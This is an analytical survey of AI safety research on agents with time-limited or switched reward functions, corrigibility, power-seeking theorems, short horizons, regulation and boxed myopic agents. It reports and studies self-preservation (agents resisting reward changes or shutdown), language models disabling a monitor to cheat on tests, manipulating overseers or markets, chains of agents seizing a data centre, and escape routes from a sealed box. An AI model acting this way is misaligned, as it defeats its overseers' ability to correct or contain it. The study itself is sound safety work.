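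Whether the right-hand sum produces a transition agent depends on whether the agent foresees the replacement. In a version of the workshop example where the paperclip machine needs the robot to operate it after t, a robot that doesn't foresee the replacement builds the machine, expecting 3 paperclips, and then leaves it idle when R′ arrives. This robot is the transition agent, and its work on the machine is wasted. A robot that does foresee the replacement knows that the machine would stand idle, so it makes the single paperclip, unless it can keep R in force. Keeping R and running the machine would yield 3 paperclips, so it would give up as many as 2 to prevent the change. A robot with the switched reward builds the cleaning machine and has no motive to prevent the change, which is already part of what it maximises.

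Everitt and colleagues illustrate these possibilities in a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal agent that maximises the left-hand sum sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. One that maximises the right-hand sum, and anticipates that a changed reward function would change its later actions, avoids the user and the tiles and collects rocks. One that maximises the same sum but plans as if its present reward function would always govern its actions does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and eventually collects diamonds. It may first push rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them.

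A drawback of the last design, Everitt and colleagues note, is that an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function will not guard it against accidents either. The result also depends on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the function, for example, the agent may have a reason to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

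Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, and treats being shut down as one kind of goal change. Hudson told three language models to make their code pass a set of tests that they could pass only by cheating. The models also learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected an intention to cheat, shut them down before they could submit the code. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of runs on average. The models had just received a goal and a description of the off switch, so the result doesn't show what they would do with goals acquired in training. Still, they weren't told to protect themselves, and they apparently worked out that shutdown would stop them passing the tests.

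### Learning of the date late

The difference between weighting and replacing is clearest when the agent starts work without knowing the date. Suppose the paperclip machine takes four days to build, and the robot at first expects R to count forever but learns about the switch after two days.

If the robot learns that its reward has been the switched reward all along, it abandons the half-built paperclip machine, which is now worthless to it, and starts on the cleaning machine, even though R is still in force and t may be weeks away. If the robot learns that the designer will replace R at t, it still wants paperclips as much as before. A machine that runs by itself is still just as useful for making them, so the robot finishes it. But the robot now has a reason to look for ways to prevent the replacement, at least if it expects to have more paperclip-making to do after t.

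A designer might try to get an agent to pursue R wholeheartedly by keeping the date secret. This works only while the agent doesn't strongly suspect that there is one. If the robot with the original three jobs assigns probability q to a switch at t and 1 − q to R counting for ever, one paperclip is worth 1, the paperclip machine 3(1 − q) and the cleaning machine 5q. The two machines are equally good at q = 3/8, and above that the robot prepares for cleaning. A belief of 38 per cent is therefore enough to change its behaviour, before anyone has told it anything or any reward has changed. If the robot instead suspects that R will simply stop counting at t, it gives up on the paperclip machine when 3(1 − q) falls below 1, at q = 2/3.

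### Dates the agent can move

The switch would often depend on an event, such as a person pressing a button or finishing a review, rather than on the fixed date assumed so far. An agent with a switched reward may then have a reason to influence the event. Suppose that ten steps remain, R gives 1 at each step before the switch, and the switch will come after five steps. If R′ gives 2 a step, the agent expects 5 + 10 = 15. Switching immediately would bring it 20, so it would give up as much as 5 to hasten the event. If R′ gives only 0.5 a step, the agent expects 7.5, and it would give up as much as 2.5 to prevent the switch. With a truncated reward it expects 5, and would like to postpone the end for as long as possible.

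Hudson's main example shows how hard it is to balance these incentives by hand. An agent heading for a target must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse such requests, its best policy is to detour to a button that disables them. If the designer instead rewards it for accepting them, its best policy is to double back over the tile to trigger more. In a related experiment, Hudson trained agents to pick fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would teach them to pick only ripe fruit. Agents that received a large reward for being updated often ignored ripe fruit beside them and pursued the supervised fruit. Averaged over the whole grid, they departed from the intended behaviour about as little as agents trained with Hudson's own method, so the fault appeared only in particular situations.

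Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent can influence its probability, and unriggable if it can't ("biasable" and "unbiasable" in some versions of the paper). Formally, let $I_X$ be the indicator of event X, taking values between 0 and 1 if it can remain uncertain whether X happened. X is unriggable if, for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′,

$$\mathbb{E}[I_X\mid h,\pi]=\mathbb{E}[I_X\mid h,\pi'].$$

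A calendar date passes this test, because step t arrives whatever the agent does. The workshop robot still built the cleaning machine, because making an event unriggable removes only the incentive to change its probability. The agent can still predict the event and prepare for it.

### The robot with the wristbands

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a riggable event, a robot at a concert entrance decides who gets a wristband marking them as an adult, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people who arrive are adults, and each person looks their true age group with probability 2/3. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one or check the person's ID, which lowers its reward by 1. If it doesn't check, there is a 1 per cent chance that a member of staff will. If they find that the robot was wrong, they correct the mistake and the robot loses 1. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for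 serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

Each half of this reward works well alone. If only the penalties at the entrance count, the robot gives wristbands to people who look like adults. If only the reward at the bar counts, the robot serves people with wristbands. When the designer adds the two halves, the robot gives a wristband to everybody.

| Policy at the entrance | Expected penalties | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
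|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for those who look like adults | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Wristbands for everybody | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |

A guess based on looks is wrong a third of the time, and staff check one person in a hundred, so the expected penalty is 1/300. Giving everyone a wristband raises the expected penalty to 1/200 but nearly doubles the number of customers. On Armstrong and O'Rourke's figures, the robot keeps giving wristbands to everyone until the penalty itself exceeds 249 times the reward for a drink. Above that level, it checks the ID of people who look young.

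The reward at the bar has the same form as the switched reward, with "has a wristband" in place of "the time is at most t". The indicator should show which reward applies, but the robot controls the indicator, so it picks the reward that is easier to earn. An earlier forum post, *cake or death*, traced this kind of problem to agents that expect their actions to change their objective in a predictable direction. Another post, *learning values versus indifference*, points out that such an agent at least has a reason to learn which objective is correct. An agent that is indifferent to the change does not try to manipulate it, but it is also indifferent to learning which objective is correct.

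For the concert, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose making the reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Because the robot can't affect what would have happened in that case, it gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes to be adults.

### Choosing which objective to learn

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) extend the idea from single events to any process by which an agent learns its reward function while acting on it. In their example, a child will become whatever a parent recommends. The mother would say banker, which is worth 10 by the banker reward function, and the father would say doctor, which is worth 1 by the doctor reward function, so the child asks the mother. Now add a penalty of 1, under both reward functions, for asking her. Asking the father is then better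 whichever career is right, but the child accepts the certain loss of 1 and still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

The same agent may also avoid asking its parents. In a small grid simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would answer "doctor", but the agent treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. It pursued the banker's money without asking, for a nominal expected reward of 4.9. It earned −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, the only one either parent would have endorsed. The agent could predict the answer, but its reward function would change only on hearing it.

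Armstrong and colleagues' thought experiment with an envelope applies directly to a designer who plans to install a new objective at t. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what it is, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. The designer could instead specify what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, which the agent can't influence. But then the designer can't use the envelope to respond to what the agent has done in the meantime. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

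An agent may be able to manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and that it is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

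### A lottery at the switch

An unriggable event with a fixed probability can still produce something close to a transition agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the method in a footnote and call it clunky. At t, a lottery comes out "yes" with a small probability p. The agent receives (1 − p)(R − pR′) if the result is yes and p²R′ if it is no, where R and R′ are now totals over the whole run.

With p = 0.01, the answer is no 99 times out of 100, and the agent then pursues R′ because nothing else counts. Before the draw, the cleaning machine's expected value is p(1 − p)(−5p) + (1 − p)p² × 5 = 0, because its contributions in the two cases cancel. The paperclip machine is worth 3p(1 − p), three times as much as a single paperclip, so the robot builds it.

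The cancellation is exact only for machines that clean regardless of the outcome. A broom that would let the robot do 5 units of cleaning if it later chose to sweep has value only when the answer is no. Its expected value is 5p²(1 − p), or as much as a twentieth of a paperclip, so the robot will still prepare for cleaning when doing so loses it less than that in paperclips. One time in a hundred, the answer is yes, and the robot goes on making paperclips with a slight aversion to cleaning.

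## How much an end date weakens the incentive to gain power

An agent whose reward stops counting at a set date still loses something if people switch it off before then. Suppose that it earns 1 per minute for T minutes, and that with probability q somebody will switch it off at the start, leaving it with nothing. It can remove this risk by spending k minutes, during which it earns nothing. Its expected reward is (1 − q)T if it goes straight to work and T − k if it protects itself first. Protection therefore pays when

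$$q>\frac{k}{T}.$$

| Time until the end date | Risk above which two minutes of protection pay |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% |
| 1 day | 0.14% |
| 1 year | about 4 in a million |
| 10 years | about 4 in 10 million |

A similar rule applies to gathering resources. If an agent has T minutes left and spends k of them on preparation that raises its earnings per minute by a fraction g, it earns more overall when g exceeds k/(T − k). For two minutes of preparation, that threshold is 25 per cent for the ten-minute agent and about 4 parts in 10 million for the ten-year one. If seizing control of a data centre takes a day, an agent with ten minutes left has no reason of its own to start.

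The threshold also rises as a fixed end date approaches. With five minutes left it is 40 per cent, and with two minutes left the agent gains nothing by preventing a shutdown, even one that is sure to happen. For an agent with a ten-minute moving window, the threshold stays at 20 per cent for as long as the agent runs.

These figures depend on several assumptions. One is that the risk comes at the start. If it is spread evenly over the period, a shutdown costs the agent only about half of its reward on average, so the threshold roughly doubles. Another is that protection always works. Suppose instead that an attempt fails with probability f, and that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. The condition becomes

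$$q>f+(1-f)\frac{k}{T}.$$

When f is 5 per cent, the threshold is 24 per cent over ten minutes and just over 5 per cent over ten years. Reliable detection of tampering by operators therefore keeps the threshold above a minimum, even over a longer horizon.

The most important assumption is that time spent on protection reduces the reward an agent can earn. An end date restrains the agent only if this is true. Suppose an agent gets a single reward for a five-minute job and has ten minutes to do it. It can spend two of the spare minutes on protection without losing any reward, so any risk, however small, is enough reason to do so.

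With a discount factor γ per minute and no end date, going straight to work is worth (1 − q)/(1 − γ) and protection first is worth $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Protection pays when

$$q>1-\gamma^k,$$

which is close to k(1 − γ) when that number is small. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) therefore takes the place of T. For k = 2 the threshold is 19 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 2 per cent at γ = 0.99, and matching the ten-year agent takes a γ of about 0.9999998. The length of a step matters as much as the factor: at 0.99 per day instead of per minute, the threshold falls to about 1 in 70,000. As γ approaches 1 it goes to zero, which is also the threshold for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

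### Counting reward functions

The k/T rule applies to an agent that earns reward by staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how common such agents are across all possible reward functions. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards among the states. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the other.

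A small example shows how the count depends on the horizon. An agent can switch itself off permanently or enter room A, where it can stay or move on to room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step are assigned to "off", A and B in some order, which gives six possible arrangements.

| Steps that count | Off is best | Staying on is best | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 4 | 0 |

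If the agent has only one step, it can't reach room B, so staying on has no advantage. Three steps are enough for it to reach B and benefit from it, and adding more steps changes nothing.

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern discounted and average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor from 0 to 1, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal if the options after it include a relabelled copy of the options after the other action. Few environments are that symmetrical. Their result on shutdown needs less symmetry but assumes that the agent maximises average reward, which is the limiting case as the discount factor approaches 1. Such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any given state, so it tends to avoid shutdown, which would keep it in one state forever. If an agent's only choice is where to settle among 100 states, one of which is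 "off", then "off" is best in 1% of the ways to assign 100 different rewards to those states.

An agent's power here means the average reward it could obtain across many reward functions. The paper shows that actions which strictly increase power at a discount factor of γ = 1 still do so when γ is slightly below 1. It leaves open whether avoiding shutdown is still optimal for most reward functions at those discount factors. It conjectures that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

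*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the kind of power an agent seeks may depend on how it discounts the future, with short-sighted agents favouring power they can use soon. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument from optimal policies to any decision-making method that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. An agent with an end date decides this way, so the argument should apply to it too, but only for outcomes it can reach in time. Three steps were enough in the example with the rooms.

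*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) accepts the theorems but disputes what follows from them. An agent that avoids shutdown need not want control over humanity, since it might keep its options open in order to save whales. The theorems' results also depend on how the environment is modelled. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. But if they would treat all of Dreamland as one dull place, the number of states is weak evidence of what agents want.

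Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises its own reward function, not the shuffled versions. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 is not lucky to have avoided the reverse values. This is the most damaging objection, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It does not affect the k/T rule, which involves no counting, but we can apply that rule only once we know what the agent is rewarded for.

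### Influence over people

An agent can also gain power by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares how a person's preferences develop under an AI system's policy with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. It finds that the horizon's length affects the incentive to influence people in three ways, which can work against each other.

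A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes N steps to change somebody's mind, a system trained on stretches of fewer than N steps never carries out the whole process.

A longer horizon can also make influencing a person more rewarding for the system. Suppose a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Influencing Bob therefore yields a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. If doing nothing scores 0, influence is the better choice when the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of problems in which a single action irreversibly changes the person's preferences. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than anything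 the system could get without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

But a longer horizon can also make a system account for the drawbacks of influence. Clickbait gets a recommender system more clicks at first but fewer later, because users stop trusting its recommendations. A system that counts only the next click always serves clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

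They conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people. The incentive also depends on which version of the person's preferences is used for scoring. If everything that happened is scored by Bob's final preferences, the AI can get a higher score by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even over a single step.

### Recklessness and depletion near the end

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has to stop when its budget runs out. In their main example, the agent is an assistant with three possible replies, and the budget is a user's patience.

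| Reply | Possible rewards | Average | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | **7** | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | **9** |

The last column differs because the agent can't lose more than its budget. If the loss is 100, the agent loses only 10 and the user bears the rest. So with one round left, it picks the extreme answer, even though the moderate one is better for the user on average. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome makes no difference, because the agent already loses everything it has. To change the agent's choice, the designer can only make a safer answer more rewarding.

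Over a long horizon, an agent with a small budget becomes cautious, because it would lose all its later rewards if the budget ran out. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stops choosing the risky action once the horizon exceeds a length somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. A rough calculation from the table gives a similar figure. With a budget of 11, one successful extreme answer brings the agent to 21, where a single loss of 20 can no longer end the conversation. Asking for detail reaches 21 safely, but takes ten rounds and earns about 63 less reward. The extreme answer has a 5 per cent chance of forfeiting later rewards worth about 7 a round, so asking for detail is better when more than about 180 rounds remain.

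The model is simple, in that the agent knows all the probabilities, plans perfectly and has a single resource. Still, it shows a conflict for anyone who shortens a horizon for safety. A longer horizon makes the agent's own survival more valuable to it, which is why it stops gambling with the user's patience.

Short horizons also encourage agents to use up whatever they look after. Suppose an agent manages a forest that grows by 5 per cent a year, and earns reward for timber. If its objective ends in ten years, it lets the trees grow until the last year and then fells them all. If its objective has no end date but discounts reward by a factor of 0.95 a year, it fells them all immediately, because waiting a year multiplies the discounted reward by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975.

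The designer can add a reward for trees still standing at the end date. This works for assets that somebody can count on that date, but much lasting damage appears only later, such as a roof that starts to leak in its twelfth year. To give the agent a reason to prevent such damage, the designer has to base the reward on a forecast of it, and the agent may then find it easier to make the forecast look favorable than to make the roof last.

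### Short horizons and the off switch

The off-switch problem is to design an agent that neither stops people from switching it off nor manipulates them into doing it. Some AI safety researchers think short horizons are an underrated part of the solution. They argue that the problem looks so hard partly because theorists tend to define advanced agents as having endless objectives. For such an agent, even a tiny chance of shutdown threatens an enormous future, which can justify almost any precaution. But engineers routinely build agents with short horizons. A robot with ten minutes to fold laundry, for example, has little to gain from a plan that takes a day.

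The k/T rule supports this argument for precautions taken in advance, but it is much less reassuring once someone is about to switch the agent off. By then q is close to 1, and an agent that can block the switch in two minutes will do so if it has much more than two minutes of rewarded work left, whatever the person's reason for stopping it. So a short end date removes most of the reason to prepare against shutdown, but the agent still doesn't accept correction.

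Greater capability also weakens the protection, because it reduces k. If the agent can disable the switch in one second, the threshold over ten minutes falls from 20 per cent to 0.17 per cent. To keep it at 20 per cent, a designer would have to cut the horizon to five seconds. A very capable agent might also do serious damage within hours, whatever its reasons.

Critics add that short-horizon agents are useful only for short tasks, and that a horizon long enough for a very ambitious project is also long enough to gain control. One reply is that people could divide the project into short runs and inspect the results between them. But successive runs may not stay independent. For example, a company might restart a trading agent each morning and judge it by that day's profit. Today's copy gains nothing by setting up good trades for tomorrow's. Yet if every copy did this, each would inherit the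 previous one's preparations, and daily profits would be higher after a while. A company that compares policies by their average daily profit over a hundred days might therefore choose one that prepares for the next day.

### A proposal to regulate long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) want the law to treat a long horizon as a sign of danger. The article was published in *Science*, and its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The article proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them,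 and that reporting should be mandatory.

They favour a ban over mandatory safety tests mainly because they think the tests would not work. A test that gave an agent a real opportunity to escape human control would be too dangerous to run. If the opportunity were fake, a capable agent might notice and behave well until it had a real one. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that years of successful tests on weaker agents would provide no information about agents that can recognise a test.

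Cohen also argued that an advanced agent would never finish protecting itself, since the chance of interruption never reaches zero and more effort can always reduce it. Under the k/T rule, a further reduction in risk is worth making only if it is larger than that ratio. An agent with no end date and little discounting can keep making such reductions almost indefinitely, while one with a near end date soon runs out of them.

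Cohen accepts that the definition also covers harmless agents. He says that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them or tell them apart from the others. He expects a ban to stop some safe systems and thinks better research could reduce how many it stops.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities, estimating the computing power needed to train an agent that has them, and restricting systems above that level. His rough figures ranged from 10 to the power of "20 something" operations to 10 to the power of "30 something". *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that limits on training computation miss agents that gain their ability from computation at run time. It proposes regulating agents by the length of the action sequences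 they can carry out autonomously. But neither measure reveals the horizon of an agent's objective.

Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate humans, because their actions should be no more effective than a person's, however much ability the imitation takes. He called the chatbots of the time an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning, with most of their strength coming from imitation. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so few leading systems would clearly qualify for the exemption.

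The proposal also leaves out capable agents with short horizons. Cohen's earlier design for a safe agent shows that he thinks these agents need much more than an end date. The agent works in a sealed room with one person, and its objective counts only reward in the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so any effect the agent has on the outside world comes after its objective horizon. The drawback is that such an agent can't interact with the economy quickly or often.

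Cohen acknowledged that a full ban might not be politically feasible yet, and suggested export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests as possible first steps. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI that dealt with harms such as mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage but did not single out long-term planning. Cohen thought the bill was not really about loss of control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month.

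## How an agent with an end date still acts on the time after it

An agent that values nothing after its end date T can still greatly affect what happens after it. Some of these later effects are means to reward before T, because someone pays for them or the agent's score depends on them. Others are side effects, which the agent has no reason to bring about or prevent. We can tell them apart by checking whether the agent would give up any reward before T to secure the effect. It would do so for a means, up to the amount of reward the means earns, but not for a side effect.

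A designer has to treat means and side effects differently. An agent looks for a way around anything that blocks a means to its objective, but it leaves a block on a side effect in place if the block doesn't make the objective harder to achieve.

### Trade with longer-lived agents

Suppose the robot with ten minutes to fold laundry earns 1 for each folded shirt and can fold two a minute, or 20 in all. It has no use of its own for resources next year, but another agent may care about next year and be able to help with the laundry now. Say a second machine offers to fold 8 shirts if the robot spends two minutes writing a program that will gather computing power for that machine for years to come. The robot would fold 4 fewer shirts itself but gain 8, so it accepts and ends with 24.

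The robot will also accept any offer above the 4 shirts its time is worth. An agent that cared about next year would consider what the program might do then, and might refuse or ask for more. An agent with long-term aims therefore has a good reason to look for sellers with short horizons.

The two sides must complete the bargain before T, since afterwards the robot has no reason to deliver anything. The buyer also can't safely provide the help first, because a robot that already has its 8 shirts gains nothing by writing the program. So the robot has to finish the work, the buyer has to check it, and the help has to arrive, all within ten minutes. This rules out many large projects. The deadline is a much smaller obstacle if the robot can hand over something valuable in seconds, such as a password.

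An agent without an end date would also want help with its folding, so the end date doesn't create this incentive. But other agents still have reasons to care about the future when the robot has an end date, and a designer who worries about those reasons has to restrict whom the robot can deal with.

### Chains of short-lived agents

The buyer can also be short-lived. Suppose that each agent runs for ten minutes and that a new one starts every five. A project needs an hour of work, after which it yields 30 to whoever holds it. The first agent does work that costs it 1, then sells the unfinished project to the second for 2 while both are running. The second also does work that costs it 1, then sells to the third for 4. If the price keeps rising by 2, every seller makes a profit of 1. The twelfth agent, which is running when the hour is up, buys the project for 22, does the last of the work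 for 1 and collects 30.

None of these agents looked more than ten minutes ahead, but together they carried out an hour-long plan. Such a plan could be to seize a data centre. Each agent only needs to know that the next one will reward it for progress. Unlike the copies of the trading agent restarted every morning, these agents don't need a company to select policies by their long-run average, because each agent gains individually.

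An agent can sell a project to a later agent only if their lives overlap, because a later agent can't reward one whose end date has passed. Some agent in the chain must also live to collect the payoff. If the payoff comes only after the last agent's end date, the last agent won't buy the project, so the one before won't either, and by backward induction the first never starts it. If no agent is known to be the last, however, even a worthless token can hold its price as long as each agent expects the next to accept it, which is how paper money works. Running the agents one at a time breaks the chain, but less gets done at once.

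### Imitating people who plan ahead

Suppose an agent runs an orchard for a week and earns reward for each decision that matches what an experienced grower would have done. The grower would plant saplings that bear fruit in five years, so the agent plants them. If the grower would sign a long lease, build up savings and resist a takeover by a neighbour, the agent does those things too. People gather resources and defend their positions for long-term reasons, and an agent that copies them well will also gather resources and defend its position, even though its own objective covers only a week. Rewarding an agent for actions that people approve of can have the same effect, since people often approve of an action for its later effects.

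An agent scored on how well it imitates a grower plants saplings to get a good score, and the fruit is a side effect. If plastic saplings scored as well for less effort, the agent would plant those. If a frost is due the following week, it covers the saplings only if the grower would. The agent therefore carries out people's long-term plans but has no reason to look for better ways to do so. This offers some protection, which is why Cohen would exempt pure imitators from a ban on long-term planning agents. A designer who wants more protection can choose tasks in which the people being copied aren't planning far ahead, such as folding a shirt.

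### Rewards that price the future

Some quantities that one can measure at T are really forecasts of what will happen later. Suppose that an AI system manages a company and that its reward is the company's stock-market value at T. Investors value the company at its cash plus the profits they expect after T, discounted at 5 per cent a year:

$$P_T=C+\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\hat\pi_n}{1.05^{\,n}}$$

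Here C is the cash and $\hat\pi_n$ is the profit that investors at T expect n years later. The manager's objective horizon is T, but its reward has a term for every year after T.

Just before T, the manager can build a factory that costs 100 and will earn 20 a year for ten years. At T those earnings are worth 154. If investors foresee all of them, building raises the price by 54, so the manager builds. If investors foresee only the first five years, they value the factory at 87, so building would lower the price by 13 and the manager doesn't build. Investors must foresee at least six years of earnings for the manager to build. The manager therefore takes earnings after T into account to the extent that investors foresee them.

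The same rule applies to undesirable actions. Skipping maintenance might save 50 now and lead to a repair bill of 200 three years after T, which is equivalent to 173 at T. The manager might also spend 10 on publicity that leads investors to expect profits worth 60 from a product that will fail.

| Action just before T | Cash | True value of later results | Value investors see | Change in reward |
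|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, investors foresee ten years | −100 | +154 | +154 | **+54** |
| Factory, investors foresee five years | −100 | +154 | +87 | −13 |
| Skipped maintenance, investors know | +50 | −173 | −173 | −123 |
| Skipped maintenance, investors don't know | +50 | −173 | 0 | **+50** |
| Publicity for a product that will fail | −10 | 0 | +60 | **+50** |

The manager wants the market to expect profit. Actual profit is a side effect that follows only when the expectation is accurate. A well-informed market can therefore lead a short-lived manager to look after a long-lived company, but the manager has an incentive to mislead the market when it is badly informed.

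This kind of reward can also restore the incentive to gain power. If investors would pay more for a company that is going to dominate its industry in twenty years, the manager has a reason to start working toward that now, however close T is. But a hidden plan doesn't raise the price, so the manager gains from a secret bid for control only if it can show investors the future profits while concealing their source. A designer could avoid all this by rewarding only profits already received, but that would bring back the neglected maintenance described earlier.

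### Doubt about whether the date has passed

Suppose the laundry robot's clock shows that its ten minutes are up, but the robot thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clock is five minutes fast. Shirts it folds now count only if the clock is wrong, in which case it has time to fold 10 more. The robot therefore carries on, because doing so has an expected value of 0.01 shirts and stopping has an expected value of zero. It would carry on even if the chance were one in a billion, since it gains nothing by stopping. In the extreme case, an agent that is sure of the time but not quite sure that time travel is impossible might devote itself to building a time machine.

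The doubt has little influence before the end date. Until then, the robot would give up at most 0.01 of a shirt, or a third of a second's work, to make sure it can keep running afterwards. So the route matters mainly when somebody leaves a capable agent switched on after its end date.

An outside switch that cuts the power at T deals with most cases, and the robot has only that third of a second to spend on defeating it. A designer can also define the end by a count of computing steps, which the agent can be more certain of than the time of day, or have the agent do nothing when the expected gain is below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 of a shirt, the robot stops unless it gives the clock error a probability above 1 in 10,000. A shutdown timer instead penalizes the agent for continuing to run.

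### Helpers without an end date

The robot might also write a program or build a second machine to help it fold. It needs the helper only until T, but if adding a rule to stop the helper then takes ten seconds, the robot loses the time to fold a third of a shirt and gains nothing. So it leaves the rule out, and the helper is still working next week, perhaps with the same reasons to protect itself as an agent without an end date. The robot doesn't care whether the helper runs after T, and wouldn't spend even a second to keep it running.

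The robot has a reason to make the helper prioritize shirts folded before T above everything else. A capable helper that wanted to fold as many shirts as possible over all time might spend its first day building folding machines, and fold nothing in the ten minutes that count. But the robot has no reason to limit what the helper does after T.

The robot is indifferent to what happens after T, so the default determines whether its programs keep running. If every program on its computer stops at T unless somebody extends it, the robot won't extend one, because doing so takes effort. This default is enough to stop a simple helper at T. A capable helper with an endless objective is not indifferent, and may try to obtain the extension for itself.

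### An agent in a sealed room

Trade, chains and long-running helpers all depend on contact between the agent and the rest of the world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter define an agent that has no such contact until its objective has ended, called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). BoMAI is the sealed-room design that Cohen later contrasted with long-term planning agents.

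The agent's objective counts only the current episode, which ends before the door opens. At each step the agent prints some text on a screen, and a human operator in the room enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator leaves early, all remaining rewards in the episode become 0.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 60 the agent persuades the operator to go outside and do something for it. The agent gives up as much as 40 in reward, and whatever the operator does outside comes too late to earn any of it back. Even an agent that knew how to take over the world would have no reason to do so.

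The operator is still a longer-lived agent, who gives reward now for text that will be useful later. The box doesn't prevent this exchange, and the boxed agent would be useless without it. In Cohen's example, a cancer researcher enters the box, asks for a research proposal, and leaves to test it. The researcher has to reward the proposal before testing it, so the reward depends on how useful the proposal is expected to be, and the agent earns it by making the proposal look promising.

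### What the room must block

The argument fails if information can leave the room during an episode. In the design by Cohen and colleagues, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded, from the inside out, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and an outer concrete box with a metal cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is in the inner concrete wall. The operator can see its screen and types by blocking laser beams, but can't reach the hardware. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the operator's job would be much less dangerous than coal mining and that a large company could afford the setup.

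The glass box design assumes that information can travel only through matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with nothing but a body and clothes, or control the release of particles that pass through glass. The hardest leak to close is sound travelling through the box's solid support. The plan is to dampen that sound and mask the rest with noise.

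In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) invited objections on a forum. One reader replied that a leak can be proved impossible only under some theory of physics, and that a far more intelligent agent may have a better theory. Cohen thought it extremely unlikely that a person and a computer with a limited supply of energy would have an unknown channel to the outside. But he agreed that the agent lacks goals in the outside world only if the box is secure. The agent's lack of ambition is therefore not a safeguard independent of the box, because an agent that discovered a leak would immediately have a reason to use it.

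### What the agent must believe

A secure room isn't enough, because the agent acts on a learned model of the world, which may be wrong. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and somebody could alter that memory after the episode. The agent might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number the memory holds some time later. Both beliefs fit all of its experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if the agent holds the second belief, it could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that rewrites the memory.

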